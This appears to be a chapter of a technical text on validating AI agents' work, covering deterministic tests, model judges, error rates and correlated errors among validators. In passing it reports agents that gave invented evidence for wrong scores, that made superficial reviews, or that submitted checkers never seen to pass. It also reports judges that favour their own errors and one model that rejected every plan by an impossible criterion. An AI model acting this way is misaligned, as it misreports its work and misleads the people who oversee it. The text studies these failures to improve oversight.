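A model can also write a deterministic test. In *VerifierBench* (2026), agents write programs that check other agents' work, and the researchers run these programs on hidden cases. While writing its checker, an agent can test it only on examples it has made up. The finished checker may give the same result every time but still test for the wrong thing.

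### Comparison with source documents

The natural evidence for a factual statement is the document it came from. *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (2026) describes a system that scores tests for Alzheimer's disease from transcripts of patients' speech. The scoring agents sometimes gave invented evidence for wrong scores. Another agent therefore checks each result against the transcript and returns any errors for correction, while ordinary functions do the counting.

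Passing the check establishes only that the content agrees with the source, not that the source is right, complete or relevant. For example, if the transcript omitted a word the patient said, the second agent could not detect the omission.

The simplest comparison searches the source for the same words or numbers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) recommends deterministic checks against sources because a model is worst at catching confident, plausible inventions. A text search works well against an invented quotation or invoice number, which will not be in the source, but less well against a real figure with the wrong meaning. A search would find €420,000 in the operator's accounts and pass the sentence, so the validator also has to read the words "two years" beside the figure.

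### Judgment by a model or a person

A model can judge criteria that are difficult to express in code, such as whether a passage supports a claim. Its approval shows that a particular model, given certain instructions and material, accepted the content. How reliable that approval is depends on how often the model errs.

The usefulness of a review also depends on what the model checked. Cemri and colleagues found that many reviewing agents made only superficial checks, such as whether code compiled or contained leftover "TODO" comments, although their prompts asked for thorough ones. A model can also apply an impossible criterion. In Afoud and Wu's study, a model rejected all five plans it reviewed, typically because a plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so no revision could have met this criterion.

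In the system by Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues, when a model finds that an agent broke a rule, the finding counts only if two further runs confirm it. This reduces false alarms caused by random variation. But the extra runs happen only when the first run finds a violation, so they can't catch one that it missed.

A person's approval also depends on what they are shown, as with a council officer who sees only the night-bus report. But for some criteria, a person's judgment is the best available evidence. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues have a specialist approve each new correction rule after a program has checked its format and its effect on other cases. The specialist knows whether the business wants the cases changed, which the program can't determine by counting them.

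### A chess move and a chess program

AutoGen's chess application checks whether each move is legal in the current position, which is an unusually clear criterion. Players write their moves in ordinary language, sometimes with a joke. According to Wu and colleagues, the board agent uses a model to translate the message into standard notation, then tries the move on a stored board. The opponent gets the message only if the move is legal. When the researchers removed this agent, illegal moves got through.

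The rules and the position completely determine whether a chess move is legal, so checking legality requires no judgment, though a legal move can still be terrible. A model also has to translate the player's words into a move, and it can make mistakes. If a player writes "knight takes pawn" and two knights could do so, the model might choose the wrong one, and the move would pass the check because it is legal.

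A program that plays chess is much harder to validate than a single move, because it has to apply the rules correctly in every position. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program by ChatDev that compiled and went through the review phases but was unusable because of runtime errors. Compiling showed that the code was valid in its programming language, but ChatDev had never checked the program against the rules of chess.

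A better test that takes little computation is to count the legal move sequences from the starting position in chess. White has 20 legal first moves. There are 400 possible sequences after Black replies and 8,902 after White moves again. A program that produces different totals has a rule wrong, but matching totals don't show that it handles castling correctly, because castling can't happen that early in a game.

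The tests also need to include illegal moves. In a similar task, MetaGPT wrote a function with rules for pawns and the comment "Add more piece logic here". Cemri and colleagues reproduce MetaGPT's tests for the other five kinds of piece. Each test checks that the program accepts a particular move, so a program that accepted every move would pass all five.

Cemri and colleagues got their 15.6-point improvement by changing ChatDev so that a run ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the work satisfied every review or the run reached a limit on rounds. The gain was five more completed programs out of 32. They attribute it to checking the work against the task's overall objective, but the new design also allowed more rounds of revision, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

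### Checking one short report

Suppose the night-bus team produces this report, which the council wanted in under 200 words with one recommendation:

> The night bus costs €420,000 a year and carries 60,000 passengers, or €7 per passenger (operator's accounts, page 12). Passenger numbers fell by 10% last year because a taxi service opened nearby. The council should therefore close the route.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
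|---|---|---|
| The format is correct | The text itself | Pass |
| The division is correct | 420,000 / 60,000 = 7 | Pass |
| The cited page contains the figure | A text search of page 12 | Pass |
| The cited page supports the claim | The words "two years" on page 12 | Fail |
| The taxi service caused the fall | Nothing in the accounts | Not established |
| The council should close the route | The council's priorities | Not established |
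| The report is useful to councillors | A councillor's reaction | Not yet known |

The first three checks take almost no resources to run, but a report that states twice the true cost per passenger passes all three and fails only the fourth.

The claim about taxis cannot be checked quickly. A program could confirm the 10% fall from ticket records, but passengers might have left because of higher fares or a new timetable. To find the cause, the council could survey former passengers or study similar routes with no new taxi service, but either could take weeks. Changing the claim is much easier. If the writer reports that passenger numbers fell after the taxi service opened, the validator needs only the ticket records and the opening date.

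The recommendation would remain uncertain even if every fact were right. Whether €3.50 per passenger is too much depends partly on how much the council values getting night-shift workers home. A validator can check that the report mentions those workers, but it can't determine how much weight the council should give them. Similarly, a program can measure sentence length and a model can estimate whether the text is clear, but a councillor can tell whether it helps with the decision.

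### The argument for deterministic checks

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using a deterministic check wherever one exists and reserving model judges for criteria that can't be checked mechanically. A stricter position would exclude model judges altogether. The argument for it can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A validator is useful only if its verdict depends on whether the content meets the criterion.
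2. A model's verdict also depends on other things, such as how persuasive the content is, which model wrote it and random variation between runs.
3. The verdict of a compiler, test or calculation does not depend on these things.
4. A checking process is only as trustworthy as its least reliable step.
5. Therefore, a validator must rest on deterministic execution and not on another model's opinion.

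The first premise is reasonable if usefulness is a matter of degree, since a verdict can be informative without being perfect. The second premise identifies real weaknesses in model judges, but it doesn't show how often those weaknesses lead to a wrong verdict.

The third premise is right about persuasion, because an persuasive argument can't change the result of a division. But a program can still pass a test by doing well only on the inputs the test covers, as the matrix program did. And if a model chooses or writes the test, the validator still depends partly on a model's judgment about what to check.

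The fourth premise holds when the verdict is right only if every step is right, but not when a model can only reject content that has already passed the deterministic checks. Such a model can't let through anything those checks would have stopped. It may catch further errors, but it may also reject good content.

Afoud and Wu's pilot is a reason to run deterministic gates before model judges, but not to remove the judges. Gates led to eight corrections and judges to one, but the pilot used only five questions and a small model, and only one of the five versions of the system had judges. No run produced a confident wrong answer, the kind of error the judges were meant to catch. Such answers did appear in informal trials with larger models, and the judge rejected some that had passed every gate.

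The main objection to the strict position is that much content has no executable test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives clear documentation as an example, and Rossiello and Subramanian note that a valid hypothesis about a set of data may still be uninteresting or misleading. If model judges were forbidden, a developer could only withhold such content, release it unchecked or have a person read it. Where people can't read everything, a model's fallible judgment may be better than none. This objection refutes the strict position but not the guide's recommendation. Developers can also rely less on judges over time by adding gates for errors that are caught repeatedly, as Afoud and Wu did with the placeholder.

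### Structured validation reports

If different checks provide different kinds of evidence, the program needs to record the result of each one separately. Rossiello and Subramanian's sample report has separate fields for syntax, schema and execution. The first two are "true" and the third is "false", yet the overall status is "VALIDATED", so a program that reads only the status would miss the "false". Their system runs the code only when sample data are available, so "false" could mean that the code failed or that it never ran. Labels can also mislead when the threshold is lower than the wording suggests, as in Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues' system, which labels a case "Fully_Compliant" if it scores at least 80%.

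Sun and colleagues' validator produces a much more detailed record, called a certificate. One model divides the agent's work into claims before any checks run. Another lists the requirements from the original task without access to the agent's answer, so the agent can't reduce the task to passing the tests provided. A third challenges the list by looking for a wrong result that would meet every requirement, or a correct one that would fail a requirement. Other model calls choose the checks, run them and review the evidence. Ordinary code then calculates the verdict, and no model can award a pass directly.

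Each check has four possible outcomes: the requirement holds, the evidence refutes it, the check is unavailable, or the check did not finish properly. The certificate also separates evidence in the trace from evidence in the delivered files. If only the trace supports the final result, the verdict is "UNVERIFIED".

The researchers tested the certificates on 36 command-line tasks, each with five attempts, some successful and some failed. Ranking by certificate put a successful attempt first on 30 tasks, compared with 24 when the same model scored the attempts from their traces. The comparison may favor the certificates, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had succeeded, and a few verdicts produce ties more easily than fine-grained scores do. Runs also took about ten times as long when agents used the method during their work.

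Most of the six misses came from the choice of what to check. On two tasks, the validator read a requirement too literally and rejected the only successful attempt. On two others, it accepted a failed attempt because it had taken its requirements from files the agent had left behind.

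## False acceptance and false rejection

Sun and colleagues' validator sometimes rejected content that met the criterion, which is a false rejection, and sometimes passed content that failed it, which is a false acceptance.

A validator's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong drafts that it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of good drafts that it rejects. Someone who receives an accepted draft needs to know the chance that the draft is wrong, which depends on both rates and on how often the generator makes mistakes.

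### The share of accepted drafts that are wrong

Let e be the generator's error rate, a the validator's false acceptance rate and r its false rejection rate. Out of all drafts, a fraction e × a is wrong and accepted, and a fraction (1 − e) × (1 − r) is good and accepted. The share of accepted drafts that are wrong is therefore

ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − r))

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites an experiment by Cai and colleagues that gives realistic values for both error rates. A language model checking answers to competition mathematics problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 drafts from each of two generators.

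| | 20% of drafts wrong | 2% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts accepted | 67 | 7 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 133 | 13 |
| Good drafts accepted | 670 | 821 |
| Good drafts rejected | 130 | 159 |
| Share of accepted drafts that are wrong | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| Share of rejected drafts that are good | 49% | 92% |

Validation more than halves the share of wrong drafts in both cases. With the better generator, however, 92% of the rejected drafts are good. That generator produces 980 good drafts and only 20 wrong ones, so even a moderate false rejection rate means rejecting far more good drafts than wrong ones.

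The rule is simpler in terms of odds. Before validation, the odds that a draft is wrong are e / (1 − e). Acceptance multiplies them by a / (1 − r), which here is 0.336 / 0.838, or about 0.40. If a equals 1 − r, the factor is 1 and acceptance carries no information, as with a program that accepts 60% of all drafts at random (a = 0.6, r = 0.4).

### The same validator with a better generator

Both a and r depend on whose work the validator checks, although the calculation treats them as fixed. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without access to the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger one.

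Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes the generators make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. A strong model may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well but reaches the wrong answer.

Suppose a validator with these two false acceptance rates passes 95% of good solutions from either generator. If the weak generator is wrong half the time, about 25% of its accepted solutions are wrong. If the strong generator is wrong 10% of the time, about 8.8% of its accepted solutions are wrong, so validation reduces its error rate much less.

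A validator can therefore narrow the gap between generators. In one test on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the researchers used GPT-4o to filter the answers of Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. The larger model's lead shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

False rejections depend more on problem difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that the validators rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Validators tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they rejected correct answers when their own were wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

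The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates won't apply to current ones. A developer who replaces the generator should measure the validator's error rates again on the new generator's drafts, because the old rates may make the validator look much better than it is.

### Executable validators that reject valid work

*VerifierBench*, published in October 2026, measures false acceptance and false rejection in the checking programs that agents write. Its 4,993 hidden cases for 222 tasks include correct solutions that use different approaches, ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attempts to get a bad solution past the check.

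Programs written by the 19 models accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, with programs that accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Crashes and missing verdicts count as errors, but the programs explicitly rejected most of the valid solutions they failed to accept.

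The results also varied with the type of task. The table gives averages over the 19 models.

| What the program checks | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls (95 tasks) | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Actions in a simulated environment, such as a bank or shop (80 tasks) | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to software (47 tasks) | 40.2% | 90.6% |

These averages misrepresent the typical validator, because most validators either worked well on valid solutions or accepted none of them. In a separate batch of 222 validators written by GPT-6 Astra, 123 accepted every valid solution, 76 accepted none, and the other 23 accepted some. Across nine models, validators that rejected every case, valid or invalid, produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections.

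On the tasks in simulated environments, GPT-5.6 Sol's validators let no attack through, but they accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions. A developer who tested them only with bad solutions would find no fault, because even a program that rejects everything would pass that test.

The researchers read the code of 16 faulty validators and found conditions that the tasks did not contain. In one shop task, the validator had to identify a customer's three office items. Its keyword list omitted "headphones", so it counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions. In a bank task, the validator's list of permitted operations left out a harmless lookup, so it rejected every solution that used the lookup.

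The agents had tested their programs before submitting them. In half of these 16 cases, they tested only solutions that happened to satisfy the unnecessary condition. In the other half, they never got a correct solution to pass and submitted the program anyway. Running one known correct solution would expose a validator that rejects everything. To expose one that accepts only that solution, the developer also needs to run different correct solutions.

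### Model judges that accept plausible answers

Gupta and Joshi's synthesis covers validators that score answers while another model is being trained, as well as before delivery. They found that language models judging answers lean towards accepting them. In Cai and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the model's false acceptance rate was twice its false rejection rate. A rule-based checker on the same problem set accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

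Some LLM judges accept answers with no content. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers submitted single symbols or stock phrases for opening a piece of reasoning as answers. Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. Both models are old, but the result shows how much the form of an answer can influence a judge.

The two findings are compatible because the validators apply the criterion differently. An executable test checks a solution against conditions that the test's author wrote in advance, and it can reject the solution for failing any of them, including a condition added by mistake. A judge can treat "1/2" and "0.5" as the same answer without a rule for it, but the same flexibility lets it accept text that only resembles a good answer.

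In the night-bus team, a program that required the words "per year" would reject a correct report that said "annually". A judge would probably accept either wording, but it might also accept the doubled cost.

However, a validator's type does not determine whether it tends to accept wrong output or reject correct output. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this depends on what the validator checks and who built it. They cite a model trained to score mathematics answers that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Executable tests can also be too lenient, for instance when they cover too few inputs. *VerifierBench* excludes 35 tasks because the original benchmark's software counted skipped tests as passed.

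Developers can measure some of these errors without asking people to label answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a method of rewriting a known correct answer without changing its meaning. If the validator rejects the new version, that is a proven false rejection. A rewrite that does change the meaning can expose a false acceptance if the validator still accepts it. According to Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of equivalent rewrites. The method suits fractions and formulas better than prose, where it is harder to guarantee that two sentences mean the same thing.

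### Checking claims against their sources

A claim is grounded if its source document supports it. Researchers often test groundedness validators on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the validator accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%.

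Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best systems reached about 79.5% in November 2026. Their own system, which combines three models, scored 79.51% on 29,320 claims, and the best single model scored 79.45%. They founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but have published its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

Small models can come close to these results. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters specifically for this task. It scored 75.7%, up from 73.8% before the training, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4o and 74.4% for Llama-3.1-405B, a general model about 100 times its size. But a model can be too small for the task. Llama-3.2-1B, with 1 billion parameters, scored 50.3%, no better than guessing.

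Two validators with the same balanced accuracy can make different errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, on 495 claims. Their balanced accuracy was nearly equal (73.8% and 73.3%), but GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims (14%), while Jev accepted 46 (23%). GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about 5 cents. The results may understate GPT-6 Astra's ability, because it used little or no reasoning on most claims.

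Even a good balanced accuracy is not enough to judge how far to trust an accepted claim. Hobbs and Hinson report enough detail to repeat the calculation from the start of this section on two of the datasets, RAGTruth (mostly supported claims) and REVEAL (mostly unsupported claims).

| GauntletScore's results | RAGTruth | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 15,102 | 400 |
| Unsupported claims | 1,269 | 1,310 |
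| Balanced accuracy | 87.8% | 90.6% |
| Share of accepted claims that are unsupported | 0.9% | 33% |
| Share of rejected claims that are supported | 66% | 1.4% |

The system's balanced accuracy is slightly higher on REVEAL, but a third of the claims it accepts there are unsupported. On RAGTruth, almost every claim it accepts is supported, but so are two thirds of the claims it rejects.

A groundedness validator may also be unfair to some kinds of writing and favor writers who copy the source's wording. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five automatic methods and found that they often disagreed with one another and were biased against text that paraphrased heavily or drew on distant parts of the source. GauntletScore has a similar weakness. On one-sentence news summaries, which paraphrase heavily, it accepted only 65% of the supported claims.

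Unsupported answers may be rare in a deployed system. *Balancing Sustainability and Performance* (Ngo-Ho, Chauvin and colleagues, 2026) examines a multi-agent application in which a validator checks each response and makes the system try again if the response is ungrounded. In a sample of 1,000 responses, the validator, which used GPT-4o, labelled 916 as grounded, 64 as small talk and 20 as ungrounded. Because it rejected just 2% of all responses, it can hardly have rejected 16% of the good ones, as the model in the mathematics experiment did. The number of ungrounded responses it missed is unknown.

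The researchers tested 28 open-weight models as replacements for GPT-4o. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used an estimated 70% less energy and closely matched GPT-4o's labels, with a macro-F1 score of 0.917 out of 1. However, no person had labelled the responses, so a replacement that copied GPT-4o's mistakes would score better than one that corrected them. The sample also had only 20 ungrounded labels, so it provides little evidence of how well a replacement detects the rare cases the validator is meant to catch.

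### Thresholds and the cost of each error

Many validators return a probability that a draft is good, and the developer sets the threshold this probability must reach for the draft to pass. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

The best threshold depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Suppose a false acceptance costs k times as much as a false rejection, and the probability that a draft is good is p. The expected cost is k(1 − p) if the validator accepts the draft and p if it rejects it. Accepting is cheaper when

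p > k / (k + 1)

If delivering a wrong report is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, the system should deliver a draft only if its estimated probability of being good is at least 90%. This works only if the estimates are accurate, meaning that about 90% of drafts given a probability of 90% are good.

The same reasoning shows when a validator is worth using. At the error rates from the mathematics experiment, a generator that is wrong 20% of the time gives about one false rejection for every wrong draft caught. Ignoring the cost of running it, the validator is then worth using if a false acceptance does about as much harm as a false rejection. If only 2% of drafts are wrong, there are 12 false rejections per catch, so a false acceptance must be at least 12 times as harmful. Individual rules can be judged in the same way. A GauntletScore rule that compares the numbers in a claim with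 those in its source rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones, so it is worth using only where a false acceptance is at least 3.7 times as harmful as a false rejection.

A developer can also use two thresholds and send uncertain cases to a better validator. In GauntletScore, two fast models check every claim, and a slower third model also checks it unless both are confident that the source supports it. They were both confident about 20% of the claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right, though the two models can make the same mistake. The other 80% of claims still needed the third model.

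Do Rosario and Atef tried a similar arrangement, keeping Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and sending the remaining claims to GPT-6 Astra. The combination matched GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy at about a third of the cost, but it accepted 19% of unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra alone. Sending the same share of claims at random worked about as well, so there was no evidence that Jev's confidence helped identify its mistakes. A probability can be useful for separating supported claims from unsupported ones even if it does little to identify which verdicts are wrong.

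False acceptance and false rejection usually harm different people. If a validator accepts the doubled cost of the night bus, the council may close a route it would otherwise have kept, and passengers lose their ride home. If the validator rejects a correct report, the team's operator pays for another draft or a reviewer's time, and the council waits longer. Hobbs and Hinson add that reviewers learn from false alarms to ignore the validator, and may then dismiss a real error it flags.

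False rejections are also easier to notice because they cause repeated drafts, delays and complaints, whereas a false acceptance looks like any other delivered report until someone finds the mistake. A developer who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too lenient. Checking a random sample of accepted drafts by hand would correct for this, but the sample has to be large. If 0.8% of accepted drafts are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no wrong drafts about 45% of the time.

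## Independence: why validators can miss the same errors

If a validator accepts too many wrong drafts, a developer may add a second one and release only the drafts that both accept. The second validator helps less the more often it misses the same errors as the first.

### What independence means

Two validators have independent errors if, among wrong drafts, one validator's acceptance doesn't change the chance that the other accepts too. The chance that both accept is then the product of their false acceptance rates. Three independent validators that each accept 30% of wrong drafts would together accept

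0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. Ten such validators would accept about six wrong drafts in a million.

Separate agents, prompts or models do not guarantee independent errors. Three validators given different instructions and running on models from different companies would all accept the doubled cost of the night bus if none of them could open the operator's accounts.

To find out whether validators' errors are independent, a developer has to count their verdicts on drafts known to be wrong. If two validators each accept 30% of these drafts and their errors are independent, both will accept the same draft about 9% of the time. If they accept the same draft 25% of the time, they mostly miss the same errors.

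### When some errors always pass

Suppose 20% of wrong drafts contain an error that no available validator can catch, and each validator accepts the other 80% with a probability of 12.5%. The average false acceptance rate is still 30%:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3

But three validators together accept about 20% of wrong drafts:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

| Validators that must all accept | Wrong drafts accepted if errors are independent | Wrong drafts accepted if 20% always pass |
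|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

The false acceptance rate of a single validator can't distinguish the two cases, because it is 30% in both.

The later validators achieve little because the earlier ones have already removed the errors that are easy to catch. Undetectable errors make up 20% of the errors that reach the first validator, 67% of those that reach the second and 94% of those that reach the third.

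### A general model of repeated checks

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, extends this reasoning to any mixture of easy and hard errors. Each error has its own probability α of passing a check, so it passes k checks with probability αᵏ. The share of all errors that pass k checks is the average of these values:

mₖ = mean of αᵏ

If a fraction p of the drafts is right, and the validators never reject a right draft, then the share of accepted drafts that are right is

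rₖ = p / (p + (1 − p)mₖ)

When α is the same for every error, mₖ is αᵏ, as with independent validators. If α varies, mₖ is larger than it would be under independence for any k above 1, so a developer who assumes independence will overestimate the benefit of every check after the first.

Errors that always pass limit reliability. If they make up a share s of all errors, then mₖ can't fall below s, and rₖ can't rise above p / (p + (1 − p)s). Suppose 80% of drafts are right and 20% of the errors always pass, as in the table. One validator raises the share of right drafts from 80% to 93.0%, and three raise it to 95.2%, which is almost the limit. Three independent validators would have raised it to 99.3%.

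Even without a ceiling, the error rate can fall slowly. Han considers a case in which no error is certain to pass but some come close, and models α with a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). The share of accepted drafts that are wrong then falls roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ, where b is larger if nearly undetectable errors are rarer. This polynomial decay is slower than the exponential decay that independent checks give.

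In Han's example, half of the drafts are wrong, the average false acceptance rate is 30%, and two verdicts on the same wrong draft have a correlation of 0.3. The table gives the share of accepted drafts that are wrong.

| Checks | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

After five checks, the failure rate is 20 times as high as it would be if errors were independent. With independent errors, each additional check soon divides failures by about 3.3. When errors are correlated, with b = 1.63, a similar reduction eventually requires doubling the number of checks.

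Extra checks can do harm if validators also reject correct drafts. In another of Han's examples, a validator accepts 67% of correct drafts and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted drafts that are correct rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after 20, because some wrong drafts pass almost every time, while few correct drafts do. Only about 18% of the correct drafts pass all of the first five checks.

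Han suggests that a false rejection causes only a delay if the system can generate another draft. But the new draft goes through the same checks, so an accepted draft is just as likely to be wrong as before.

The model's main assumption is that the verdicts on a draft are independent once α is fixed. This fits repeated calls to one validator whose answers vary at random, but it is a simplification for several validators with similar weaknesses. Han acknowledges that very different validators would each need their own α. The model also can't represent validators that compensate for one another's weaknesses. Han tested the model only on simulated data.

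### Testing on the generator's own errors

The values of α are specific to each pair of generator and validator. A validator may catch nearly every error a developer plants in a draft and still miss the errors its generator tends to make. It can also miss far more of one generator's errors than of another's, as described in the previous section.

Han therefore proposes collecting wrong drafts from the actual generator and running the validator on each of them several times. Two verdicts per draft are enough to estimate the correlation:

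correlation = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

In the example with 20% undetectable errors, the validator accepts 30% of wrong drafts in a single check and 21.25% in both of two checks, so the correlation between the two checks' results is (0.2125 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.58.

The ceiling is much harder to measure. Han simulated one case in which 10% of errors always passed and another in which the same 10% passed 97% of the time. If half of the drafts are wrong, the ceiling is 91% in the first case and 100% in the second. Han could barely tell the two cases apart with five verdicts per error, but could with 50.

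### Whether models accept their own errors more often

A validator that uses the same model as the generator may share its weaknesses. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged all 20,394 wrong answers the six had given, without being told which model had written each one, for a total of 122,364 verdicts.

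Some validators accept more content overall, and some generators make more convincing mistakes. The researchers used a regression to separate these two effects from any extra tendency of a model to accept its own errors. They report that tendency as an odds ratio, where 1 means no extra tendency. If a validator would accept 50% of comparable errors by other models, an odds ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own, and 8.53 means about 90%.

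All six models accepted their own errors more often, but they might accept all their own answers more often, right or wrong. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Jin and colleagues measured how many percentage points more often each model accepted its own answers than other models'.

| Validator | Odds ratio for own errors (95% interval) | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers |
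|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 13.0 points | 14.0 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 36.0 points | 10.0 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 18.1 points | 8.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 14.0 points | 13.1 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 5.8 points | 12.9 points |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 18.7 points | 4.8 points |

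On average, the preference was 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that general self-preference can't fully explain the odds ratios. Without Gemma-4, however, the average would be 3.3 points. MedGemma has the highest odds ratio but favored its own right answers just as much as its wrong ones, so general self-preference could explain its result.

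Either explanation is a reason for developers not to let a model check its own work unaided. But the models tested were small and did the task badly, and about half of their verdicts were wrong. The odds ratios may be quite different for the strongest models or for text.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

Validators can also share errors when none of them wrote the content. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

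The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges that would give an equally stable average:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Two of these judges would count as about 1.4 votes, and five as almost 2. Adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

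A majority vote of the panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In Kohli's simulation, independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the judges may have agreed on a reasonable answer that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the panel had 1.99 effective votes, and its majority vote was right 92.7% of the time.

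*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. A misleading option or a mistake in the answer key could produce some of this agreement even if the models had nothing in common.

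More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results don't show whether this has happened with the models of late 2026.

### Whether a different model helps

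A validator from another model family can reduce the risk that the check repeats the generator's weaknesses. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are. If a generator solves 60% of problems and 75% of its accepted solutions are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, gains were largest when the generator and validator came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself.

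Validators accepted more wrong solutions when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. However, a strong model that checks other families' work mostly sees solutions by weaker models, whose mistakes may be easier to catch, and this could account for some of its larger gain. Jin and colleagues' regression adjusts for such differences between generators, so its result is better evidence that a model has particular trouble catching its own errors.

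Using validators from several model families does little to make them independent. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.437 between the two OpenAI judges and 0.389 between judges from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective votes.

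*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports the same problem on difficult science questions, where GPT-4.1 and Claude models were sometimes confident in the same wrong answer. The models shared errors more often than chance would predict, but the comparison covered only 46 questions and found too few shared errors for the difference to be statistically significant.

Combining the verdicts differently doesn't help much either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* warns that methods that treat judges as independent can be confidently wrong, and proposes methods that model the dependence between judges. In Kohli's tests, established methods of weighting judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. An alternative that accounted for correlations between judges closed 21% on one task but did worse than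 a plain majority vote on another.

### Whether different evidence, criteria or tools help

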